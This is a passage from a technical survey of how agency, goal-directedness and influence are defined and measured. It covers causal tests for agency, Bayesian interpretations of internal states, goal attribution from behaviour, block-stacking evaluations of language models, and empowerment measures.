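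### How the test can fail

The simplest failure occurs when the agent does not know about the change. If the experimenter moves the cheese in only one trial, the mouse will go right as usual and succeed with probability 0.3. Its behaviour in that trial is not evidence against its agency, because it had no chance to learn. Kenton and colleagues concede that measuring a settled policy with perfect precision would require infinitely many trials, so a negative result from a short experiment is weak evidence.

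An agent may also notice a change without acting on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied language-model agents moving through grid worlds described in text. They estimated what the agents believed about the state of the world and how they valued their actions, and found that the agents often represented this information more reliably than their behaviour reflected it. If such an agent learned that the cheese had moved but kept going right, the test would record no adaptation. From behaviour alone, the experimenter could not tell this agent from one that had missed the change.

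Two agents with the same goal cause a different error. If a robot helps a person whose preferences it must infer from their behaviour, and both score the result in the same way, the first algorithm draws the right arrows, but the second merges the robot and the person into one agent. The second algorithm also misses an agent whose choices serve its goal only through its reputation. If another agent never sees the individual choices but reacts to the policy behind them, no chain of effects leads from any single choice to the goal, and the algorithm labels the decision an ordinary chance event.

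Testing for agency by intervention assumes that someone has already found suitable variables. The LessWrong post *but where do the variables of my causal model come from* uses total cholesterol as an example of an unsuitable one. LDL and HDL cholesterol have opposite effects on heart disease, so the effect of "raising cholesterol" depends on which one rises. A badly chosen variable in a model of an agent could give similarly inconsistent results.

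It can be equally hard to separate mechanisms from ordinary variables. Commenting on an online summary by Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov argued that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it or observe it except through its variable. Leventov also pointed out that people can change their policy in response to a single event, whereas the test treats the policy as fixed within a trial. One of the summary's authors replied to a related objection that repeated trials provide a natural division, because whatever carries over from trial to trial can count as a mechanism. This works well for a mouse in a laboratory but helps less with a person who faces a decision once.

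### Thermostats, reflexes and frozen policies

If someone rewires a thermostat's heater to cool the room, the thermostat keeps following its old rule, so it is not an agent under the causal definition. The thermostat and the design process that created it are an agent when taken together, because the design process would have responded to the rewiring.

Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most policies produced by reinforcement learning. Suppose engineers train a small network on the mouse's task under the original rules and then freeze its weights. The network goes right. If the engineers had moved the cheese before training, the network would have learned to go left, but if they move it afterwards, the network keeps going right and its success rate falls from 70% to 30%. The arrow from the cheese to the policy therefore exists only when the training process is counted as part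 of the system. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

In the online discussion, one author applied this reasoning to a spinal reflex, which would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world. The reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. The author suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that are agents in their own right. Humans would qualify, since they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but ants probably would not.

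One objection is that the test counts too many systems as agents. A chair and its carpenter, taken together as one system, pass the test because the carpenter would have built the chair differently for a heavier sitter, even though only the carpenter adapts. The reply is that where to draw the system's boundary depends on the question, as it did for the coding assistant.

The verdict on frozen policies also fits poorly with common usage, including by some of the same researchers. In an essay on agency from a causal perspective, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues count policies trained by reinforcement learning as agents, and write that AlphaGo pursues its goal more coherently than a human. They treat agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including the number of available options and the speed and effectiveness of adaptation. A frozen Go network scores high on some of these and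 very low on adaptation to new rules.

### Models that adapt within their context

Some networks respond to new rules even when their weights are frozen. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) describes how an agent can acquire this ability from another policy's recorded behaviour. In the recordings, the policy first experiments on a causal system by setting its variables one after another, then uses the results to pursue a goal. In the experiments, agents that had learned this pattern could repeat it on systems with new causal structures.

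Whether such a system is an agent depends on what counts as a trial. If a trial is the whole run, the system's policy is a fixed map from everything it has seen to its next action. If a trial is a single action after the experiments, the earlier steps count as earlier trials, and the rule for choosing the next action depends on the effects of actions. The second reading fits the mouse better, since the mouse also adapts by remembering past trials. The definition does not require the adaptation to be stored in weights, so a model that adapts within its context can be an agent on this reading. Kenton and colleagues allow for this, since they deny agency to learned policies only "in general".

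MacDermott and colleagues handle such cases by measuring how fast a system adapts. They use Daniel Dennett's scale, on which systems adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. A species may grow thicker fur over many generations, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat. MacDermott and colleagues place language models at the top of the scale because people can teach them some things in a prompt.

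A direct test for the coding assistant would swap the effects of two commands, so that the one that ran the company's tests now only lists them. An assistant that keeps its earlier attempts in its context could discover the swap and change its choice, while the same model with an empty context would keep writing the old command. The experimenter would then give both commands the same effect to see whether the new preference disappears.

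An assistant could pass the test by simple copying. If its software keeps only successful attempts in the context, swapping the commands changes which attempts succeed, and so changes what the model copies. The selection software then does part of the adapting, and the system that passes is the model together with its memory. The gains that Mirtaheri and colleagues measured from a record of past successes fit this description, but their experiment was not a causal test because it did not change the effects of the model's actions.

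Learning from context is also not enough to make a system an agent. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a frozen model reads records of real experiments and predicts the results of new experiments that a separate policy proposes. Adding records changes the model's predictions, but it would probably change them just as much if nobody used the predictions. If so, the model would fail the second check, like the network that always steps towards the cheese.

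### How agency emerges during learning

Kenton and colleagues show how the arrow from the world's rules to a policy arises for a gambler who repeatedly chooses among slot machines. The machines' odds affect the first payout, which affects the gambler's policy in the second round. If we leave the events of the first round out of the graph, an arrow runs directly from the odds to the policy.

In the master's thesis *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, Ånestrand (2024) develops this into a general method. The method starts with a step-by-step graph of the whole learning process, in which *update edges* run from events to the mechanisms they modify, such as from a payout to the gambler's policy. It then produces a second graph that describes only the stable behaviour after learning has converged. This second graph may contain decisions and goals even if the first contains no goals.

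In the thesis's main example, a system sees a signal A, which is 0 or 1, and sets B to 0 or 1. A third variable, C, is then 0 or 1, with odds that depend on a fixed parameter r. At first the system chooses B at random. Whenever C is 1, the probability that the system makes the same choice the next time it sees that signal rises by 0.05, and whenever C is 0, it falls by 0.05. The system stops adjusting when the probability reaches 0 or 1. If r is above 0.25, C is more often 1 when B is the opposite of A. If r is below 0.25, C is more often 1 when B copies A. The update rule only adds and subtracts, but the policy the system settles on depends on r, so in the stable description B is a decision and C is its goal.

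Ånestrand ignores a small chance that the system will settle on the worse policy, but this chance is small only when one choice is clearly better. As r approaches 0.25, the choices become equally good and the chance approaches one half. For some settings, the system can also stop itself from learning. Once it has settled how to respond to one signal, its behaviour prevents the other signal from ever occurring again, so its response to that other signal stops changing. An experimenter who later presented the missing signal would learn little about the system's goal.

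The method's main limit is that it requires the policy to converge, and the thesis provides no general way to establish that it will. Ånestrand acknowledges that a person who constantly changed their mind would count as part of the environment. The method would also exclude a coding assistant that adds to its notes every day, because an agent that keeps accumulating memories never reaches a stable distribution of states. The method can still be a useful approximation if the changes are slow. However, a converged process need not be an agent, and the modeller still has to work out what, if anything, it optimises.

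### Applications to trained networks

Kenton and colleagues worked through their examples on paper and did not run the algorithms on a trained network. In the online discussion, one author said that an algorithm to list all the agents in an environment was "not possible, at least not yet". This author values the test mainly because someone could carry it out in principle, which helps make informal arguments about agency precise.

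Later research has mostly studied related properties. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) score how well a goal accounts for a system's behaviour, the second in environments more complex than small grid worlds. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, looks for conditions under which causal discovery can extract an agent's causal knowledge.

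In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), Pigozzi and Levin tracked *causal emergence*, the degree to which an agent has unique predictive power over its own future, in the internal representations of reinforcement learning agents. In successful agents, causal emergence early in training consistently predicted the final reward. But this measure is further from the causal test than its name suggests, because it concerns how a network's internal states predict later ones. A network could score highly on it without changing its policy when its actions have new effects.

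A high score need not come from learning. *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence* (2026) reports that a recurrent network, which feeds its internal state back into itself, had the overall quantity before training because of its architecture. Training changed the quantity's composition and how its components responded to changes in observation noise.

Okcu and colleagues intervened on the reasoning of trained language models. When they transplanted the beginning of a model's reasoning from one decision into another and forced the model to act, the action followed the transplanted reasoning. Editing the model's internal activations during the reasoning gave only limited control over the action. These experiments help locate what inside the model produces an action. The causal test for agency would instead change what the model's actions do, without changing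 the model itself.

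## Attributing beliefs and goals to a system

In the causal test for agency, we change what a system's actions do and check whether the system adapts. Another approach is to check whether we can consistently, or usefully, describe the system as having beliefs and goals. This approach starts from Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Taking the *physical stance* instead means predicting its behaviour from its make-up and the laws of physics. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two stances on examples from Dennett. For a thermostat, the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For AlphaGo's move-choosing network, the goal of winning at Go can be stated in a few words, while the mechanical description is a huge list of weights.

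Control here means influence, but in some of the definitions below, the influence only has to exist in the model that an observer attributes to the system.

### Reading beliefs into internal states

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) defines when an observer may attribute beliefs to a system. It models the system as a *machine* with a set of internal states, a set of inputs, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and input. An *interpretation map* ψ assigns each internal state y a belief, which consists of a probability ψ(h | y) for each hypothesis h about the outside world. The observer also supplies a model φ(s | h), the probability of input s if h is true.

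The interpretation is *consistent* if the following holds whenever the machine can move from state y to state y′ on input s:

ψ(h | y) φ(s | h) = P(s | y) ψ(h | y′).

Here P(s | y) is the probability of input s under the belief assigned to state y. The equation is Bayes' rule, which requires the belief assigned to the new state to be the old belief updated on the input.

Consider a machine that counts heads and tails. Its state is a pair of numbers (i, j) that starts at (1, 1). Each head adds 1 to i and each tail adds 1 to j. Let h be the coin's probability of landing heads, and let the belief in state (i, j) be the Beta distribution, whose density is

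h^(i−1) (1 − h)^(j−1) / B(i, j),

where B(i, j) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. At (1, 1) the density is the same for every h, so the average estimate of h is 1/2. After one head, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by h and rescales it to 2h. This is exactly the Beta distribution for state (2, 1), and its average is 2/3. In general the average is i/(i + j), so a tail on the next toss would bring it back to 1/2. The machine only ever adds 1 to a number, but its states change as a careful statistician's beliefs would.

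Not every machine allows this. If a machine can move from the same state to either of two states on the same input, both must represent the same belief, because the old belief and the evidence are the same. The only exception is when the old belief gave that input zero probability. Bayes' rule is then undefined, so any new belief is allowed. Suppose a fault gives the counter a tiny chance of jumping from any state to any other, whatever the input. Then the only consistent interpretations are trivial, with every state representing the same belief. This is true however small the chance is, because the equation depends only on which moves are possible.

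### Consistent beliefs can be wrong

The counter has other consistent interpretations. Suppose the observer's model allows only two coins, initially equally likely, the first landing heads with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25. Each head then multiplies the odds that the coin is the first one by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After one head, the first coin has probability 0.75, and the next toss has a 0.625 chance of heads, compared with 2/3 under the Beta interpretation.

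After ten heads and ten tails, the machine is fairly confident under the Beta interpretation that the coin is close to fair. Under the two-coin interpretation, it is certain that the coin is not fair but has no idea which way it is biased. Virgo and colleagues conclude that a system's internal dynamics cannot determine which interpretation is correct. They leave open whether other facts could, such as what a designer intended or what evolution selected for.

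A consistent belief can also be false, because the definition of consistency does not refer to the real environment. If the counter receives strictly alternating heads and tails, its estimate for the next toss will stay close to 1/2 even though every toss is predictable, because its model treats tosses as independent and cannot represent the pattern. The good regulator theorem, by contrast, concerns models of the system that a regulator actually controls.

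### From beliefs to agents

A counter has beliefs under these interpretations but does not act on them. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds outputs and goals. The observer proposes a POMDP, including its rewards, and an interpretation map from the machine's states to beliefs about the POMDP's hidden state. The beliefs must update consistently, and in every state the machine's output must be the optimal action for the belief assigned to that state. Biehl and Virgo call the machine together with such a POMDP an agent. The machine never observes the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation.

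A hard-wired thermostat can meet both conditions. Suppose the hidden state is whether the room is cold or warm, and the sensor reports it correctly. In the observer's model, a warm room stays warm with probability 0.9 whether or not the heater is on. A cold room becomes warm with probability 0.9 if the heater is on and 0.1 if it is off. The reward is 1 for each step the room is warm, minus 0.1 for each step the heater is on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to heat when the room is cold and not when it is warm, which is what the thermostat does.

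The same thermostat fails the adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues. If someone rewires its heater to cool the room, its internal rule stays the same, so Biehl and Virgo would still interpret it as an agent, but one with a false belief about heaters.

Biehl and Virgo check whether an interpretation is consistent with a system's workings, whereas Dennett asks whether it improves predictions. Their test requires knowing what happens inside the system, which they admit is a strong assumption.

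The updating must also be exact, which is a further limit. Suppose the coin counter has little memory and halves both counts whenever their sum reaches 100. Halving leaves its average estimate the same but makes the belief less certain without new evidence, which Bayes' rule does not allow in this model. The Beta interpretation therefore fails, though most people would still say the machine was estimating the coin's bias. Brains and trained networks at best approximate Bayes' rule, so the most natural interpretations of them will usually fail too.

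Contrived interpretations satisfy the definition more easily. For any deterministic machine, we can propose a hidden state that copies the machine's internal state, and a reward for whatever the machine does in that state. The beliefs then update exactly and every output is optimal. Biehl and Virgo present their definition as an example of the kind of answer they want, and it needs a criterion for choosing the thermostat's interpretation over one like this.

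### Attributing goals from behaviour alone

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) attributes beliefs and goals to a system from its policy alone, without using its internal states, and assumes that the observer knows the policy in full. The observer attributes a *teleo-environment* to the system, which is an imagined environment that receives the system's actions and returns observations along with a hidden signal of success. The attribution is permissible if the policy maximises the probability of at least one success. The teleo-environment thus represents both the system's beliefs about the world and its goals.

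The beliefs attributed this way update by an unusual rule. Suppose a player needs to succeed at least once in two rounds. In round one it succeeds with probability 0.9 but does not learn the result. In round two, action A works only if round one succeeded, and action B works only if it failed. Choosing A gives a 0.9 chance of at least one success, while choosing B guarantees one. The optimal player therefore chooses B, as if it were sure that round one had failed, because its choice matters only in that case. Ordinary updating instead puts the probability that A will work at 0.9, which seems to favour A. McGregor and colleagues call the optimal player's rule *value-laden filtering*. They show that the attributed environment can always be rewritten so that ordinary Bayesian updating works, by removing every success after the first.

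The mathematical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that a policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic. To show that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment, one can choose an environment in which the first departure from the policy removes all chance of success. This account can therefore explain even a stone's fall by attributing to the stone a belief that any other path would make success impossible.

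Every deterministic system behaves optimally for some combination of beliefs and goals, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by their behaviour. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot identify which attributions are natural or useful, and suspect that the answer lies in limits on memory and computation. Such limits change the results. For example, a driver who cannot remember whether they have already passed an exit may do best by choosing at random whether to turn off. That policy is optimal among policies without memory, but no attribution of beliefs and goals to it updates by value-laden filtering.

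### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues deal with contrived goals by making them improbable. Their observer considers two explanations of a system's behaviour, each with a prior probability of 1/2. A *device* follows a rule from inputs to outputs, while an *agent* chooses the best actions for some goal, with occasional mistakes. If M_d and M_g are the probabilities that the device and agent explanations give to the observed actions, then

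P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

In the most general version, a description that takes ℓ bits gets a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The comparison then favours the explanation that compresses the behaviour into fewer bits. Explaining the stone's motion by an elaborate fear of leaving its path would take far more bits than explaining it by Newton's laws.

One problem is that a device description could consist of a goal plus a short program that works out the best actions for any goal. However complex the behaviour, this description would be longer than the agent description by at most the length of the program. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing the problem with a prior that also penalises computing time.

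A simpler version was tested in a grid world, where a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle can be described as an agent heading for one of the balloons, or as a device reacting to its last move and what is in front of it. The device can face 24 such situations, with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion deterministic rules it could follow.

Suppose the triangle is already facing right, with the other balloons behind it, and moves ten squares right across open ground to the red balloon. If the triangle is an agent, this path has a probability of 1/4 (for choosing red) times 1/11 (for making ten correct moves in a row, averaged over all possible error rates), or 1/44. If it is a device, the corresponding formula gives a probability of 1/880. The odds are therefore 20 to 1 that the triangle is an agent.

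This result depends heavily on which explanations the observer considers. "Keep going" is also a simple rule, and if the observer gave it half of the prior weight among devices, the odds would be about 22 to 1 that the triangle is a device. A longer path that went around obstacles to reach the balloon would be better evidence for a goal. Orseau and colleagues found that some paths are better described as a device's and others as an agent's. A system that switches goals can still count as an agent if it does so rarely.

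### Scoring goal-directedness

A probability of being an agent does not tell us how strongly a system pursues a particular goal. For this, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, based on how well a goal predicts the system's actions. For each average reward that a policy could achieve, the method takes the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a range of predictions, from complete incompetence to perfection, with no assumptions beyond the goal. The score for a single decision with n options is

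G = max E[log π̂(a) − log(1/n)],

where a is the system's action, E is the average over what the system actually does, and the maximum is over the predicted policies π̂.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives that move probability 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, as would one that always moved away, because the measure also counts avoiding an outcome as a goal.

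Scores add up over decisions, so ten such choices could yield 6.9. Scores from tasks of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable. A system that cannot affect an outcome always scores zero for it. The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff and wind, enlarging the target area lowered the optimal policy's score for that target, because more policies would have done well by chance.

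The measure can also fail to separate means from ends. If actions affect a goal only through some intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for that variable as for the goal. A mouse on ice therefore scores at least as high for its position as for the cheese, whereas the causal test can distinguish the two. The choice of variables also matters, because any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for the goal of performing its own actions. A language model's score for producing its own text would therefore provide very little information.

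### Language models that stop measuring

A system can also score low because it lacks the skill to reach a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate skill from effort. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full capability − random performance).

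A score of 1 means the model uses its full capabilities, even if it solves the task imperfectly, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

The tasks involve stacking three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In the first task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In the second, it knows the heights and must choose how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the third, it must also build those towers, but a random action replaces one in five of its actions, and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes interrupts it. The fourth task combines measuring, planning and building.

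To estimate a model's full capability, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately. For the tallest-tower task, they recorded the model's errors when it only had to measure one block. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair 17 cm. If the simulated builder averaged 16.8 cm but the model averaged only 16.2 cm, the model would have gained 1.2 cm over a random pair when it could have gained 1.8 cm, so its goal-directedness would be 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

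They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with shortfalls too small to be certain. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

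In the building task, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the towers. Their goal-directedness was therefore lower, despite their building skill. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" modestly improved its tower-building, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it worse. Even with encouragement, it performed far below what its measuring skill allowed.

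All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Everitt and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies.

### What a low score can show

A low score in these tasks is evidence that a model did not use skills it had shown elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues tested whether models do worse simply because a larger task puts more text in their context. The Gemini models generally did better when led through the same steps one at a time in a single long context than on the whole task, so length alone does not explain the shortfall, at least for most of those models. Nor does the shortfall seem to come from failing to see how the steps fit together. Judging from the logs, the models nearly always saw this, although in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

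The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a low score does not show that a model has no goals. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or to finish quickly, and a model that pursues those goals will take fewer measurements. A high score on one task does not always carry over to others. Several models reached full goal-directedness when dividing blocks of known height but not on other tasks.

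Mistaken beliefs can also make a goal-directed system look aimless. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which was given a whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square. Its share of optimal moves fell from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

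A useless key affected the model's moves. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training data that keys matter in games.

To look for mistaken beliefs, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network, called a *probe*, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but often missed walls. They then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. They take this as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Okcu and colleagues,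 by contrast, found that language-model agents often represent the world more reliably than they act on it.

The 57.9% is weaker evidence than it looks. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so some matches will occur by chance. The match was also highest in fairly open grids, at 88.4%, and lowest in mazes, at 37.4%. If the model acted on the reconstructed grid, its moves should fit that grid better than the real one, but averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid and 86.9% on the real one. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to using only the single most likely position for the agent and the goal, which discards the model's uncertainty. Allowing several candidate positions raised the match above that for the real grid, but also made a match easier to achieve.

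A probe resembles an interpretation map because it turns an internal state into a belief about the world. But the researchers trained the probe to recover the real grid and did not require its beliefs to follow Bayes' rule. It can therefore find information in the model without showing that the model uses it. When Arghal and colleagues edited activations in single layers at the positions the probe had read, the model's moves did not change.

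## Measuring how much an agent can influence

We can measure how much an agent could change its environment without first deciding what its goals are, so "control" in this section means influence. Control theory has a yes-or-no test of whether inputs can steer a system to any state, and information theory measures influence in bits.

### Controllability

A system is *controllable* if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. For linear systems there is an exact test. Suppose the state x is a list of n numbers that changes according to

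xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ,

where u is the input, the matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the input affects it. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, which means that its columns span all n dimensions. B gives the directions in which the latest input pushes the state, AB gives the directions in which the previous input has pushed it by now, and so on.

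Two identical rooms that share one heater fail the test. Let the state be each room's temperature in degrees above the outdoor temperature. At every step each room keeps 90% of this excess, and the heater adds u degrees to both rooms, where u can be negative. B is then (1, 1) and AB is (0.9, 0.9). These point in the same direction, so the rank is 1. The heater can warm or cool both rooms together, but it can't make one warmer than the other.

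If the second room is draughtier and keeps only 80% of its excess, AB becomes (0.9, 0.8), the rank is 2, and the system passes the test. Suppose both rooms start at the outdoor temperature and we want to make only the first one degree warmer. The heater first adds 10 degrees to both rooms. Heat loss reduces these gains to 9 and 8 degrees, and the heater then removes 8 degrees from both.

These inputs are large for a one-degree change. If the second room kept 89.9% of its excess, the system would still pass the test, but the first input would have to be 1,000 degrees. The test only shows whether steering is possible with unlimited inputs, so it doesn't measure how much influence a real heater has.

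### Empowerment

Empowerment measures influence as an amount. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 by treating the world as a noisy communication channel, into which an agent sends actions and from which it receives observations. The capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, write the one-step version as

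E = max I(A; S),

where A is the action, S is the next observation, and the maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the actions. The agent's own habits therefore make no difference. The effect of each action has to come from intervening on it.

If a mouse can step left or right and always ends up on the side it chose, its empowerment is 1 bit. For the mouse on the ice, whose steps succeed with probability 0.75, empowerment is 1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.19 bits. This is the mutual information when the mouse picks its side with a fair coin, and no other way of choosing gives a higher value because the two sides are symmetrical. At a success rate of 0.5, empowerment is zero. At 0.25 it is 0.19 bits again, because a step that usually goes the wrong way is as predictable as one that usually goes the right way.

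When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can produce. For example, an agent on a large grid that can move in four directions or stay put can reach 13 squares in two steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. In a corner it can reach only six squares, or 2.58 bits. When results are noisy, researchers usually compute the capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts with all actions equally likely and repeatedly raises the probability of those whose results differ most from the average.

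Salge and colleagues compare empowerment to a combination of controllability and its counterpart, observability, because an effect the agent cannot sense adds nothing to empowerment. But controllability and observability are measured in whole dimensions, while empowerment can take any value from zero upwards and does not require a linear system.

### Acting on feedback

Klyubin and co-authors' version for several steps is *open-loop*: the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance, and only the final observation counts. Philippe Capdepuy proposed a *closed-loop* version, in which each action can depend on what the agent has observed so far. As Abel and colleagues present it, this version is the maximum, over the available agents, of the *directed information*

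Σ I(A₁ … Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁ … Oᵢ₋₁).

Each term is the information that the actions so far provide about the current observation, beyond what earlier observations provide. Reversing the roles of actions and observations gives a measure of plasticity, which can conflict with empowerment.

Suppose a mouse presses one of two levers, each of which lights one of two lamps. The wiring is equally likely to be normal or crossed, and stays the same for two presses. If the mouse chooses both presses in advance, it has no influence over which lamp lights second, so its open-loop empowerment is zero. If it can watch the first lamp, it learns the wiring and can light whichever lamp it chooses second, so its closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

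Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most settings. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) give a counterexample in which an agent has to react to dangers in a grid world. The open-loop measure severely underestimated empowerment there, and agents that maximised it headed for places where they had little influence. Gregor and colleagues compare the open-loop approach to crossing a road after deciding every step in advance. Agents that maximised the closed-loop measure stayed near the centre of the grid.

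### Possible, believed and actual influence

Empowerment as defined so far measures how much influence the environment allows an agent. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call this *objective empowerment*, and distinguish it from *subjective empowerment*, which uses the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions. They also define *actual empowerment*, which takes the agent's preferences into account instead of assuming that it chooses freely. The mouse on the ice has an objective empowerment of 0.19 bits. If it believes the ice isn't slippery, its subjective empowerment is 1 bit. If it always goes right, its actual empowerment is zero, because a choice that never varies carries no information.

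None of these measures quite matches what the agent can really do. Wilson and colleagues call that *true empowerment* and concede that they have no operational definition of it. Objective empowerment overstates it when, for instance, a mouse could open a latch but will never work out how. Actual empowerment can understate it. In an example they take from Polani, a footballer in front of an open goal has only one option that fits the aim of scoring, so actual empowerment is low even though the player could still kick the ball elsewhere.

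Knowledge also changes what an agent can reliably bring about. In Wilson and colleagues' main example, a mouse can enter the left or right arm of a maze or visit a cue. One arm contains cheese and the other a shock, placed at random, and the cue shows where the cheese is. The arms are traps, so after entering one the mouse observes the same thing whatever it does.

Before the mouse moves, both arms offer the same even chance of cheese or shock, so it effectively has two options, an arm or the cue, and its empowerment is 1 bit. Inside an arm, its empowerment is zero. After visiting the cue, it can predict a different observation for each of its three actions, so its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The cue changes only what the mouse knows, so someone who already knew where the cheese was would have calculated 1.58 bits from the start.

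A mouse that wants cheese always visits the cue and then enters the arm with the cheese, so its actual empowerment is zero throughout. This is a problem for using actual empowerment to measure ability, because the mouse gets the cheese every time.

Many machine learning papers draw a related distinction between *potential empowerment*, the maximum available from a state, and *effective empowerment*, the information that a particular policy, or set of policies, actually carries into the future. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) compare potential empowerment to a hiker standing on a peak where many trails begin, and effective empowerment to a hiker who sets off down one of them. A hard-wired thermostat can have potential empowerment, but its effective empowerment is zero once we know the room temperature, because the temperature determines what the thermostat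 will do.

### Influence over things that do not matter

Empowerment counts all distinguishable results equally, whether or not anyone cares about them. An agent that maximises it may therefore prefer operating a panel of switches with distinct but useless effects to doing the task it was built for.

Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, proves that for any whole numbers n and m above 1, there is a finite, deterministic environment in which an agent that maximises empowerment chooses a distractor with m bits of settings and learns none of the n bits it needed to know. Suppose a robot that maximises empowerment has time either to inspect a lock with 16 possible internal states or to operate ten light switches. Inspecting the lock would give it 4 bits of knowledge but no influence. The switches offer 10 bits of influence, so the robot operates the switches and learns nothing about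 the lock.

Csaky's remedy is a relevance test. A variable counts only if setting it would improve the agent's later evidence about a chosen target or change its later reward. Setting the light switches does neither, so they don't count. An algorithm that combines this test with a reward for reducing uncertainty about the target makes the right choice in these environments, provided its estimates are exact. But the test requires someone to choose the target, whereas Salge and colleagues presented independence from any task as one of empowerment's main attractions.

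The same problem comes up in practice. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximise empowerment in large simulations. Their method learns a range of skills, which are policies with recognisably different results, and uses them to estimate a lower bound on the empowerment of each state. A second policy then learns to reach states where the estimate is high. The researchers restricted which variables counted, to keep the agents from exploiting meaningless ones.

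In one simulation, an ant shared a walled arena with a ball. When all 42 variables counted towards empowerment, including the angles of the ant's joints, the ant moved to the central area and stayed there. When only the ball's position counted, the ant went to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions. In Crafter, a game about gathering resources and surviving, only the agent's inventory counted, because otherwise the agent might have been rewarded for a skill that lowered its health. The agent unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best previous method that explored without external rewards. It also built shelters and fought off enemies. Maximising empowerment can thus produce useful behaviour, but here that behaviour depended partly on which variables the researchers chose to count.

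That choice can also change the result in a very small problem. In a widely used software version of the cheese maze, the mouse also observes its own position. Each of its actions then has a different result, so its empowerment reaches the maximum before it knows where the cheese is. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about.

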